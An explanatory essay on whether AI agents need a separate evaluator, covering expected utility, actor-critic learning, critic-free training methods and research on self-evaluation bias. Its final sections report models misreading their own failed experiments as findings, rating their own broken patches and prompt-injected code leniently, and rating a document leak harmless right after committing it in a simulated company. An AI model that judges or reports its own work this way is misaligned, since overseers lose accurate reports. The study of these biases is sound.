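# Whether an AI agent needs a separate evaluator for the outcomes of its own decisions

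## Deciding, acting and judging the result

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect what happens. People, thermostats, firms and computer programs that write software are all agents in this sense. Every agent has a decision-maker, the part that picks the action. Many also have an evaluator, inside or outside the agent, that scores plans or outcomes as better or worse. Designers of learning machines have long had to decide whether to make the evaluator a separate component. The choice has become more pressing now that companies run language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, as agents that work unsupervised for hours.

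Different fields use different names for the decision-maker and the evaluator. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from numerical scores, the decision-maker is a "policy" or "actor" and the evaluator is usually a "critic". Engineers who build agents out of language models tend to call them a "generator" and a "grader" or "judge". In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, Sutton (2022) argued that psychology, economics, control theory and neuroscience describe decision-makers in much the same way, despite their different terms. Sutton's model has four internal components: one for perception, one that quickly maps the current situation to an action, one that estimates how desirable the situation is, and one that predicts what an action would lead to. Few actual agents have well-developed versions of all four.

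### A shop that orders stock

Suppose an agent orders either 10 or 20 units of stock for a shop each week. Weekly demand is 10 units with probability 0.7 and 20 units with probability 0.3. Each leftover unit costs the shop 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs it 4.

| | Cost if demand is 10 (probability 0.7) | Cost if demand is 20 (probability 0.3) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 10 | 0 | 40 | 12 |
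| Order 20 | 10 | 0 | 7 |

The last column weights each cost by its probability: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 40 = 12 for the small order, and 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 for the large one. The agent should order 20, although demand for only 10 is more than twice as likely.

This is the expected-utility rule at work. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is; in the shop, the utility of an outcome is simply its cost with a minus sign. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the expected utility of an act A is

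EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of the outcome given the act, and U(o) is its utility. The rule is to choose the act with the highest total.

To guide a choice under uncertainty, an evaluator has to get the distances between outcomes roughly right, as well as their ranking. If a missing unit cost 2 instead of 4, the ranking would stay the same (no waste and no shortage is best, leftovers come next, shortage is worst), but the small order would now have an expected cost of 6 against 7 for the large one, so the right choice would change. The encyclopedia gives the example of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. If the utilities are 10 for walking dry without an umbrella, 5 for carrying one and 0 for getting wet, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, leaving it at home is better,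 by 4.4 to 4. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no decision.

The outcome is the state of the world that follows the action, as distinct from any report of it. In the shop example, the outcome might be that ten units are still on the shelf on Saturday night. If a clerk miscounts them, the outcome stays the same, but an evaluator that relies on the count will give a different score.

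A reward is a number the agent receives, in training or in operation, as a score for what has just happened, such as, perhaps, −10 for that Saturday. A utility function rates outcomes whether or not the agent receives a score. A value function is a learned prediction of the total reward that will follow from a situation. The agent receives the best possible reward for a week that ends with neither waste nor shortage, but the value of the shop's situation may still be low if a cheaper rival is about to open next door. Sutton likens such an estimate to an intuition, which comes to mind quickly and independently of its justification, though it may draw on long experience.

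A world model is the agent's internal means of predicting what its actions would lead to. Here it consists of the demand forecast and the arithmetic that calculates leftovers or shortages from an order and a level of demand. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the term more widely, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Predicting an outcome doesn't establish whether it is good, and an action can change a lot without doing much good. In the text-based household tasks described in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), opening a cabinet may produce a long list of objects that have nothing to do with the goal, while heating a mug produces one short line of confirmation and satisfies a condition on which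 the whole task depends.

### Before the act and after it

An evaluator can judge a plan before the agent acts or an outcome afterwards. Before the agent acts, the world model generates imagined outcomes, the evaluator scores them, and the agent favours the actions that score well. Sutton calls this planning. After the agent acts, the evaluator can use evidence of what happened. The two judgements may differ even when both are correct. For example, the order for 20 units has the lower expected cost, but it leaves ten units unsold in seven weeks out of ten.

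An agent may use an evaluator's verdict to choose among actions, to learn, or to decide whether to stop or try again. The evaluator must meet different requirements for each use.

Gao and colleagues measured the first two on ALFWorld, the set of text-based household tasks that includes the mug example. Their critic estimates the probability that the current policy will eventually complete the task from a given situation. At every step, the policy proposed four candidate actions. When the agent took the majority choice, it completed 56.9% of 274 test games. The researchers then tried each distinct candidate for one step in a copy of the game, had the critic score the resulting situation, and had the agent take the highest-scoring action. Success rose to 70.4% with no change to the policy, so the critic's scores added information about the actions that the majority vote did not use.

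Some settings, such as a shop, have no copy of the world in which an agent can try actions first. When a world model's predictions replaced the trial steps, the success rate was 66.4%, which preserved most of the gain. The model predicted 99.7% of observations exactly when they followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. Judging an action before taking it therefore depends on a forecast that is least reliable when the action reveals something new.

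The second use is learning. Gao and colleagues trained the policy towards the actions that the world model and critic selected in 500 fresh games, without any reward from the tasks themselves. Acting alone afterwards, the policy improved from 57.1% to 65.3%, while training on majority-vote labels from the same games left it at 56.9%. The policy keeps this improvement after the evaluator is removed, which doesn't happen when the evaluator is used only to pick the next action.

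The third use appears in a system for building web applications that Prithvi Rajasekaran of the AI company Anthropic described in March 2026. One instance of Anthropic's language model Claude writes the application one feature at a time, and another grades it on several criteria, each with a minimum score. If any grade falls below its minimum, that stretch of work fails and the first instance receives a detailed account of what went wrong. The system uses the grades only to decide whether to continue or send the work back, not to change the model's weights.

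### Four kinds of separation

An evaluator can be separate in several ways, and a design may have one kind of separation without the others.

Separation of function means that the score is a quantity distinct from the choice. For example, an agent might work out scores of 12 and 7 and then pick the lower one. An agent that has learned to answer "20" every Monday lacks this separation, however good the answer is, because it contains no score that anyone could inspect or correct.

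Separation of parameters means that a different network or program produces the score. (Parameters are the learned numbers that fix how a network behaves.) An evaluator can work without this separation, as Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed in *SAPO* with a single language model that both acts and estimates value. A language model scores every item in its vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. *SAPO* sets aside two vocabulary items that the model may never output and uses the difference between their scores as the estimated value, once before the model writes its action and once after. On ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online store, the method matched the success rate of PPO, a standard training algorithm that normally keeps a second network as critic, and it cut peak memory use by 24.8%. Training for better actions and training for better estimates both change the same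 parameters, and the researchers had to shrink the numbers the model was learning to predict, which they think kept the two from interfering.

Separation of information means that the evaluator works from evidence the decision-maker did not have. Giving the evaluator its own parameters does not guarantee this. During ordinary training, the critic of Gao and colleagues adds a small set of its own parameters to a base model it shares with the policy, but it reads the same text as the policy: the goal, the recent history and the available actions. In the Anthropic system, the same model builds and evaluates the application, but the evaluator opens the finished application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would, so it can find a button that doesn't work even though the code looked fine.

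Separation of authority means that the decision-maker cannot change or override the verdict. If the shop installed a program that blocked any order with a forecast cost above 10, it would stop the order for 10 units and let the order for 20 through, and the agent could not override it. The program has authority but no information of its own, so if the forecast is wrong, the veto is wrong too. An auditor who counts the stockroom by hand has independent information, but no authority if the manager is free to ignore the report.

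Evaluators also differ in how much authority they have. The evaluator in the Anthropic system can fail a piece of work, but the generator has a say in the standard, because the two instances negotiate what will count as finished before each stretch of building. Gao and colleagues' critic decided every action in the selection test. In the training method they built later, the critic shapes what the policy learns but has no part in the agent's decisions after training.

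### One network for prediction, choice and judgment

Much of the theory of rational choice assumes that an agent can be divided into distinct parts. The expected-utility rule uses a probability and a utility for each outcome, and in the formula neither depends on the other. Reinforcement learning also separates the whole agent from the source of its reward. Sutton formally places that source in the world because the reward is outside the agent's direct control, so the authority to judge outcomes is separate from the agent by definition.

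Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, question how well such divisions apply to real agents. In the traditional scheme, an agent searches through its possible actions for the one that scores highest under some function, like a person trying to get the best result in a video game. The player is outside the game and never has to think about their own brain. A physical agent is part of the world it acts on and made of the same stuff, and its parts can change and work against one another. An evaluator built into such an agent is one of those parts. Whether the decision-maker can tamper with it depends on how the machine is actually built, which a diagram with an arrow marked "reward" does not show.

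Language models blur the inner lines as well. Zhu explains how a single network comes to do both prediction and choice. Write out an agent's history as one long text in which observations and actions alternate, and train a model to predict whatever comes next. Where the next item is an action, the model is learning to choose; where it is an observation, the model is learning how the world responds. In symbols, given a history and a task,

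P(action, next observation) = P(action) × P(next observation | action),

and the same parameters, trained in the same way, supply both factors. Zhu adds a caution: a model that continues such texts plausibly may still predict badly when somebody intervenes in an unfamiliar way, or over long stretches of time.

That formula has no term for how good the observation is, and Zhu takes the reward as given. But the same network can also judge how good it is. Liang and colleagues' reserved vocabulary items are one way to do this. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes another, in which a single language model chooses actions, predicts what would follow them, and writes out its evaluations in words.

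The drawback of this convenience is that an error in the model can also distort its score. Suppose the shop's model has wrongly learned that demand never exceeds 10. It will order 10 units, predict that all of them will sell, and score the plan as perfect, with an expected cost of 0 when the true figure is 12. Evaluation is a separate function here, because the score is a distinct quantity, but it does not reveal the error. A second network trained on the same sales records could easily repeat the mistake, whereas a count of the customers who left with nothing would expose it.

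People disagree about whether an agent needs a separate evaluator. One argument for having one is that an agent can improve its choices only if something distinct from those choices estimates how good their results were. Another is that an agent grading its own work will accept mistakes that an outside judge would catch. Opponents reply that an agent working for an evaluator's score will end up pursuing the score even where it is wrong. A middle position is to build the evaluator into planning, so that the agent uses it to compare predicted outcomes but does not treat its approval as the goal. Which position is right for a given agent depends a good deal on what its evaluator has to know and whether anyone can establish that its judgments are reliable.

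## The case that learning from outcomes needs a separate evaluator

An agent learns from consequences when it changes later choices based on how earlier ones turned out. It must therefore tell better results from worse ones, and a record of events alone isn't enough to do that. The shop's agent may know that it ordered 20 units and that ten are still on the shelf, but it has no reason to order differently next week unless something counts unsold stock as a loss.

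*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, uses a chess program to show why an agent needs a separate evaluator. The program may perceive that it has checkmated its opponent, but it needs a performance standard to classify checkmate as good. The textbook's learning agent therefore has four parts. A performance element chooses actions, and a critic compares the results with the standard. A learning element uses the critic's feedback to modify the performance element, and a problem generator proposes experiments that might reveal better actions. In the chapter's example, an automated taxi swerves left across three lanes, the critic registers other drivers' swearing, and the learning element forms a rule against such turns.

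The chapter also describes an animal that lacks this kind of feedback. A female sphex wasp drags a stung caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and comes out to pull the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again. She will repeat this dozens of times without learning that the plan is failing.

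Russell and Norvig say that the performance standard must be fixed and should be thought of as "outside the agent altogether", because the agent must not adjust it to fit its own behaviour. For a similar reason, they define success by the state of the environment. If success depended on the agent's opinion of its own performance, the agent could become perfectly rational by deluding itself. People do something like this when they decide they never wanted a prize they failed to win.

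### A score that follows from the choice

A little arithmetic makes the argument stronger. Many learning algorithms, known as policy-gradient methods, raise or lower the probability of an action in proportion to the score that followed it. Suppose the shop's agent receives the same score c every week, whatever it orders and whatever sells. The average change to the agent is then

Σ π(a) × c × ∇log π(a) = c × ∇Σ π(a) = c × ∇1 = 0,

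where π(a) is the probability of choosing action a and ∇ marks the change in the agent's parameters that would most increase what comes after it. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the pushes cancel. The agent drifts at random and learns nothing about stock.

Now suppose the score is the agent's own confidence in its choice. If the agent starts by placing the small order, 10 units, in six weeks out of ten, it gets 0.6 for each small order and 0.4 for each large one. Training favours the small order until the agent never places the large one, even though the large order is cheaper on average. More experience doesn't help, because the score doesn't depend on sales. In a milder case, Gao and colleagues trained a policy on its own majority vote, and its success rate didn't improve.

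MuZero is a Google DeepMind program that learns to play games and to predict how they will unfold. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems built on the same principles as the brain, points out that MuZero would play random moves forever if its reward were always zero.

The argument applies only to learning from consequences. Russell and Norvig note that a taxi can learn how well its brakes work on a wet road by comparing its predictions with what happens, without any outside standard of success. A language model learns to continue text in much the same way, and it can learn a lot of competent behaviour by imitating people who write well. But an agent still needs something to score its trials if it is to improve on those examples through trial and error.

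### Turning a rare score into a frequent one

Scores often arrive late. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983), a learning system had to push a cart to keep a pole hinged to its top upright. The system got feedback only when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of its track. By then it had made many pushes, any of which might have been the mistake.

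Their system had two elements. One learned which way to push, and the other, the "adaptive critic", learned to predict failure. Once the critic had learned that some positions tended to come shortly before a fall, it predicted failure more strongly as soon as the cart entered one of them. The first element could learn from that change without waiting for the pole to drop. Engineers now call this arrangement actor-critic. Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, related it to dynamic programming, which calculates the best decisions from an accurate model of the system. An adaptive critic instead learns its predictions from experience.

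The pole-balancer therefore had two evaluators, a fixed failure signal and a learned critic that predicted it. Sutton's common model keeps this division, with reward coming from the world and the value function inside the agent. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Sutton prefers this to a goal state that the agent must reach, because a goal state can't represent an ongoing task, such as keeping a shop stocked.

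Sutton's rule was to include only components that matter to many of the disciplines that study decisions, and internal evaluation easily met that standard. Control engineers have long used "cost-to-go" functions, and psychologists have the older idea of secondary reinforcement, in which something becomes rewarding because it tends to lead to a reward. Some neuroscientists have proposed that brief bursts of the brain chemical dopamine signal the error in a prediction of future reward.

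### One actor-critic update

The error is the difference between what the critic predicted and what it has reason to believe one step later:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the critic's prediction before the action, and V(s′) is its prediction for the situation that followed. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and lower values make later rewards count for less. The shop can use γ = 1.

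Each week counts as a complete episode. The agent nearly always orders 20 units, and its critic has learned that this leads to an average reward of −7.

1. On Monday the critic predicts V(s) = −7.
2. The actor orders 20 units.
3. Customers buy 10, so ten are left over and the reward is −10. The episode is finished, so V(s′) = 0.
4. The error is −10 + 0 − (−7) = −3.
5. The critic moves its prediction a fraction of the way towards the result. With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction goes from −7 to −7.3.
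6. The actor becomes slightly less likely to order 20, in proportion to the same error.

In a busy week, all 20 units sell, so the reward is 0 and the error is +7. Weighted by how often each kind of week occurs, the average error is 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × 7 = 0. The prediction stays near −7, and the updates to the actor cancel out.

An average error of zero means that the critic correctly predicts what this policy earns. The agent can find out whether another policy would earn more only by trying something else. If it orders 10 units instead, the error is +7 in an ordinary week and −33 in a busy one, which averages −5. This is the difference between the small order's expected reward of −12 and the prediction of −7. The agent therefore learns to place the small order less often, even though its reward is better than predicted in seven weeks out of ten.

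Subtracting V(s) doesn't change the average update, because the prediction is the same whichever order the agent places, so the cancellation shown earlier applies. But a good prediction makes individual updates vary less, so the agent needs fewer weeks to learn the same thing.

V(s′) matters when an episode lasts longer. In a two-week episode with a starting prediction of −14, if the first week is busy and the second looks normal, the error is 0 − 7 + 14 = +7. Suppose instead that on Saturday a rival shop announces its opening, and the critic has learned that demand will certainly be 10 next week. With another order of 20 on the way, the critic predicts −10, and the error shrinks to +4 before the shop has lost any money.

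But the −10 is only a forecast. Using a prediction in place of a result that hasn't arrived yet is called bootstrapping, and it passes the critic's mistakes on to the actor.

### Fixed drives and learned forecasts

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed the same division for machines that would learn as efficiently as animals. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a "cost module" that computes a single number for the agent's discomfort. One submodule, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, so training can't change it. It measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a breach of its built-in behavioural limits. The other submodule is a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic cost. The agent aims to keep intrinsic cost low over the long run.

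In a talk that spring, LeCun (2022) said the trainable part is equivalent to a critic in reinforcement learning, but also represents subgoals. The actor searches for a sequence of actions with a low predicted cost, and those actions can then be used to train a faster policy that acts without searching. By July 2023, LeCun (2023) was calling the design "objective-driven AI", with the same division between intrinsic cost and critic.

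The proposal leaves open the hard question of what the immutable part should take as input. Raw camera images are a poor basis for judging whether a person nearby is in distress. The world model's internal representations are far more informative, but they change as the model learns, so a fixed formula applied to them could slowly come to measure something else.

An account Byrnes first published in early 2022 divides the brain in a comparable way. It assigns more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, to a "learning subsystem" whose outputs are useless at birth and improve with experience. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a "steering subsystem" built by evolution, which supplies the rewards, among other things. A squirrel and a person may have broadly similar learning machinery, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts. Byrnes argues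 that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the steering subsystem. One reason is that a cortex that only predicted its sensory inputs would model how things are but not how they ought to be.

In this account, the steering part has the same problem as LeCun's intrinsic cost, since it has no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or popularity. It relies instead on its own sensory processing. Visual signals, for example, go to the superior colliculus in the brainstem as well as to the visual cortex, and a mouse flees from an expanding dark shape overhead without learning what a hawk is. The brain's evaluator would then have its own source of information as well as its own function, though that information would be much cruder than what the system it trains can use.

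Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls this account a remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature, but the account remains contested. Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, to reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. That disagreement is mostly about how much is built into the learning part of the brain at birth. An animal born with a lot built into its cortex could still need rewards to learn from what happens to it.

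In the January 2026 revision of the series, Byrnes made the design of reward functions a research priority. Future programmers of a brain-like system could write any reward function they liked, but Byrnes says nobody knows which one would keep the system from being indifferent to human welfare. The reward function would also have to withstand an agent that could tamper with it.

### Dropping the critic

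Language models offer a test of how much learning depends on a separate evaluator. PPO normally uses one, called a critic, which is typically as large as the policy itself. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek got strong results with its reasoning model R1 using group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which has no critic. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most open-source developers then gave up critics, citing the memory they use, the simplicity of training without them, and the unreliability of their value estimates.

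In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question and a checker scores each one. The algorithm then compares each score with the group:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. The group mean serves the same purpose as V(s) in the error formula, and no network has to learn it.

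This saving has three drawbacks. All the steps in an answer share one advantage, so a pointless detour on the way to a correct result gets the same +1 as the useful steps. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The agent also has to attempt the same task several times from the same starting point, which it can do easily with a mathematics problem but not at all with a real week of trading.

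Dividing by the standard deviation can also do harm. Suppose the shop has a simulator that replays recorded weeks, and the agent tries each order twice on the same week. In an ordinary week, the small orders earn 0 each and the large ones −10 each, which gives advantages of +1 for small and −1 for large. In a busy week, the small orders earn −40 each and the large ones 0, which gives −1 for small and +1 for large. The division has removed the difference between a loss of 10 and a loss of 40. Because 70% of weeks are ordinary, the small order's average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training leads the agent to choose it even though the large order is better on average.

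A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. The small order then gets +5 in ordinary weeks and −20 in busy ones, for an average of −2.5, so the agent learns to order 20. Wei and colleagues used this variant for their main comparisons on simulated control tasks, because the division can give too much weight to groups whose differences carry little information.

### Training with and without a critic

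In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) at the technology company ByteDance aimed to show that a critic is worth having if it learns properly. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available language model, and measured its average percentage of correct answers on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Training method | Learned critic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | yes | 5 |
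| GRPO (DeepSeek's result) | no | 47 |
| DAPO, a refinement of GRPO | no | 50 |
| VAPO | yes | 60 |
| VAPO without advance training of the critic | yes | 11 |

The critic in plain PPO did far more harm than good, and the model stopped reasoning and answered immediately. The critic began as a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score complete answers, and its estimates for unfinished ones were badly off. PPO also mixes the final reward with the critic's estimates, and at the usual setting the reward's influence shrinks by 5% with each token (a word or piece of a word) between it and the choice being evaluated. After 100 tokens about 0.6% is left, so learning depends almost entirely on the critic's estimates.

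VAPO trains the critic on real results before the policy starts to change, and has the critic learn from the undiluted final reward. Without the undiluted reward, the score was 33. However, the ten-point lead over DAPO doesn't isolate the critic's contribution, because VAPO makes other changes too. One is an extra training term that teaches the policy to imitate correct answers, without which the score was 54.

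Wei and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in November 2026, with more than 1,200 training runs in which PPO and GRPO used the same objective for the policy. The result depended on batch size, the number of attempts the agent learns from in each update. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, while GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. On long tasks that required typing commands into a computer, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, but the methods were within 0.6 points of one another at 2,048.

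The explanation they offer is a trade between noise and bias. Each update is an estimate of the direction that would raise expected reward fastest. They approximate its agreement with the true direction, where 1 is perfect, by

c / √(1 + ν/B),

where B is the batch size, ν measures the noise, and c is the agreement the method would reach with unlimited attempts. A critic can reduce the noise, but bootstrapping from its mistaken predictions also lowers c, and a larger batch can't repair that.

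In a hypothetical example, a method with a critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and a method without one has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. At a batch size of 100, the method with the critic does better, by 0.57 to 0.30. The two are equal at 1,500, and by 10,000 the method without a critic is ahead, by 0.95 to 0.80.

Longer tasks move that crossing point to larger batches. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, GRPO's measured noise rose from 144 to 4,032 as episodes lengthened from 5 actions to 200. In the longest episodes, PPO with light bootstrapping was still ahead at the largest batch tested, 65,536. PPO with no bootstrapping, which only subtracted the critic's prediction from the result, scored almost the same as PPO with the lightest bootstrapping. Most of the benefit there seems to have come from subtracting a good V(s).

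On the command-line tasks, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 using about a quarter of the computing, 91 hours of processor time against 342. At the largest batches, GRPO reached the same level with 18 to 29% less computing than PPO. These results come from one starting model for mathematics and one for command-line work, and the command-line runs weren't repeated. The critics also had information that the policy lacked. In mathematics they had the reference answer and a solution, and in the command-line tasks they had the grading tests and target state. Some of their advantage may therefore come from this extra information rather than from having separate parameters.

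Critics may also have room to improve. *VAPO* argues for critics on the grounds that they can trace the effect of each step. However, *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that PPO's critics distinguish one response from another but largely miss changes in value within a response. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that methods with a value model learn more from each attempt than methods without one, and that critics that generate text eventually outperform conventional ones.

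### What learning can do without

Every method in these comparisons keeps something that scores outcomes. A program checks the final answer on mathematics problems, and hidden tests check the final state of the computer in Wei and colleagues' command-line tasks. GRPO removes the learned critic but keeps the checker.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) comes closest to removing the checker. The researchers took a policy and a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, froze the critic, and continued training the policy with the critic's adjusted predictions as the only reward. When those predictions were used as a continuous score, the policy outperformed one trained with the checker throughout, but then lost the gain. The critic had learned from the checker, so it could replace the checker only for a while.

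A separate value function is much easier to do without. *VIMPO* (2026) derives a value function from the policy and ties it to the rewards of complete answers, so there is no critic to train. *SAPO* also gets its estimates from the policy's own network. The argument from learning therefore supports requiring a score that depends on the outcome and a standard that the agent can't rewrite, but it isn't a general reason to add a second network.

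A learned critic is still often worth using when attempts are expensive or impossible to repeat. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from reinforcement learning outside language models that group averages generally can't replace a learned critic. The shop is in this position because it can't run the same week twice.

The score also doesn't have to come from a different system. An agent that counted its own leftovers on Saturday could learn as much as one with an auditor, if it counted them correctly.

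## The case that agents misjudge their own work

The second argument for a separate evaluator is that agents often judge their own work badly. Whatever caused a mistake, such as a misread instruction or a bad forecast, is usually still there when the agent checks the result.

### Why the same evidence can't reveal the error

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) presents a mathematical model of how people judge their own choices. Suppose someone has to say whether an object on a screen is moving left or right. The true direction, d, is −1 for left and +1 for right. The decision-maker receives a noisy sample of d, X_act, and answers "right" if X_act is above zero and "left" otherwise. The evaluator receives its own noisy sample, X_conf. The two samples may share some of their noise, and the correlation ρ measures how much.

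The evaluator's confidence in the answer a is

z = P(a = d | X_conf, a),

which is the probability that the answer matches the true direction, given the evaluator's sample and the answer itself.

The evaluator has no access to X_act, so it has to infer its likely value from the decision-maker's answer, as it would if the answer came from another person. If the evaluator's own sample favours neither direction, an answer of "left" from a fairly accurate decision-maker is also a reason to believe "left". Fleming and Daw cite an anagram experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues that fits this prediction. People were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones when they rated their confidence after answering rather than before.

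An evaluator that has exactly the same sample as the decision-maker, and draws the same inference from it, can never find that an answer is more likely wrong than correct, because the decision-maker would then have given the other answer. If the sample makes "right" 70% likely, the decision-maker answers "right" and the evaluator is 70% confident in that answer. If the sample makes "right" only 30% likely, the decision-maker answers "left" and the evaluator is again 70% confident. If p is the probability of "right", the evaluator's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, which is never below 0.5. The evaluator may still be less sure of some answers than others, and that can be a good reason to ask for help.

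Between complete independence and complete overlap, the evaluator catches some errors. Suppose the two samples are equally noisy and the decision-maker is right 84% of the time. The model then gives these results:

| Correlation between the samples | Share of errors that the evaluator judges more likely wrong than right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 0% |

The evaluator's sample is equally accurate in every row. The evaluator catches fewer errors as the correlation rises because its sample is more likely to be misleading in the same way when the decision-maker's sample is misleading.

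People do catch some of their own errors, often very quickly. A brain signal called the error-related negativity appears around the time of a wrong response. Fleming and Daw take such findings to suggest that the brain keeps the evidence for a decision partly separate from the evidence for judging it. An agent can also receive more evidence after acting, or keep processing what it already had. Their model is therefore a reason to give the evaluator different information or a different way of using it.

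### When the checker has the same blind spots

Suppose an agent gets 20% of its decisions wrong, and a checker reviews every decision. If the checker misses 30% of the errors, 6% of all decisions (0.2 × 0.3) are undetected errors. If it misses 80% because it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, the figure rises to 16%, so the check achieves little.

Adding more checkers doesn't necessarily help. A second checker that also misses 30% of errors would cut the 6% to 1.8% if its misses were independent of the first checker's, but would leave it at 6% if it missed the same errors. So a checker's record on other agents' mistakes may be a poor guide to how many of this agent's mistakes it will catch, and somebody has to measure that separately.

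One reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggested why a language model might favor answers from another copy of itself. To check an answer, the second copy in effect answers the question again and compares the results. Two copies of one model will agree more often than two different models, so the second copy is more likely to mark the answer correct than a different model would be. The reader pointed out that the same would be true of one person answering the question on two occasions.

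### Models judging their own writing

Early research on how language models judge their own work studied their preference for it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reviews much of this research. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues showed that OpenAI's GPT-4 could recognize its own writing, and they linked this ability to a preference for that writing. Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to familiarity, since models give higher scores to text they can easily predict, which includes their own. In 2025, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that models also favour the output of closely related models, so a checker from the same family may not be very independent.

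The preference can extend to machine writing in general. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) borrowed a design from research on hiring discrimination. They had models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, choose between two products or two academic papers, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently tended to choose the option described by a model.

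Self-preference isn't always a mistake, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. But according to Khullar and colleagues, a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues used questions with checkable answers and found that a disproportionate share of the harm from self-preference occurred when the model was wrong.

*DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Huang and colleagues' 2024 finding that models' self-correction is unreliable without outside feedback. Tsui and colleagues reported in 2025 that models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors that came from somewhere else. Lack of ability can't explain that difference, because the errors were the same.

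Newer models still make errors that somebody has to catch. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports tests of six models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI does regularly. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October test in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran a pilot experiment on other language models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. GPT-6 Astra had this evidence that something was wrong but misread it, and presented the failures as a key finding about what the other models could do.

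### Leniency towards an action just taken

Khullar and colleagues tested whether models rate their own actions more leniently even when the quality of the action stays the same. They compared three ways of asking a model for a rating. In the first, the user supplied the action in a new conversation. In the second, the action appeared as the model's own previous turn. In the third, the model produced the action and the rating in a single reply.

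One test used patches, or proposed code changes, for problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues reported in public software projects. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers scored the ratings by the probability that a randomly chosen working patch was rated higher than a randomly chosen broken one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Who rated GPT-5's patches, and how | Separation |
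|---|---|
| GPT-5, in a new conversation | 0.99 |
| GPT-5, after its previous turn | 0.92 |
| GPT-5, in the same reply as the patch | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with the patch shown as its own previous turn | 0.99 |

GPT-5 judged its own patches very accurately when it saw them in a new conversation. It was less accurate when the patch was part of the conversation it was continuing, mainly because it rated broken patches higher. Claude Sonnet 4 hadn't written the patches, and its ratings didn't get worse when it saw them in the same format. The format therefore mattered most when the model had written the patch itself.

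Telling a model "you wrote this" made very little difference to its ratings. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the instructions named the model, another model, or nobody as the author. Giving the model more room to reason before answering didn't consistently help either.

Some models were far more lenient when judging their own work. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve code that followed a prompt injection (a malicious instruction hidden in the material a model reads) when the conversation implied that the code was its own. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

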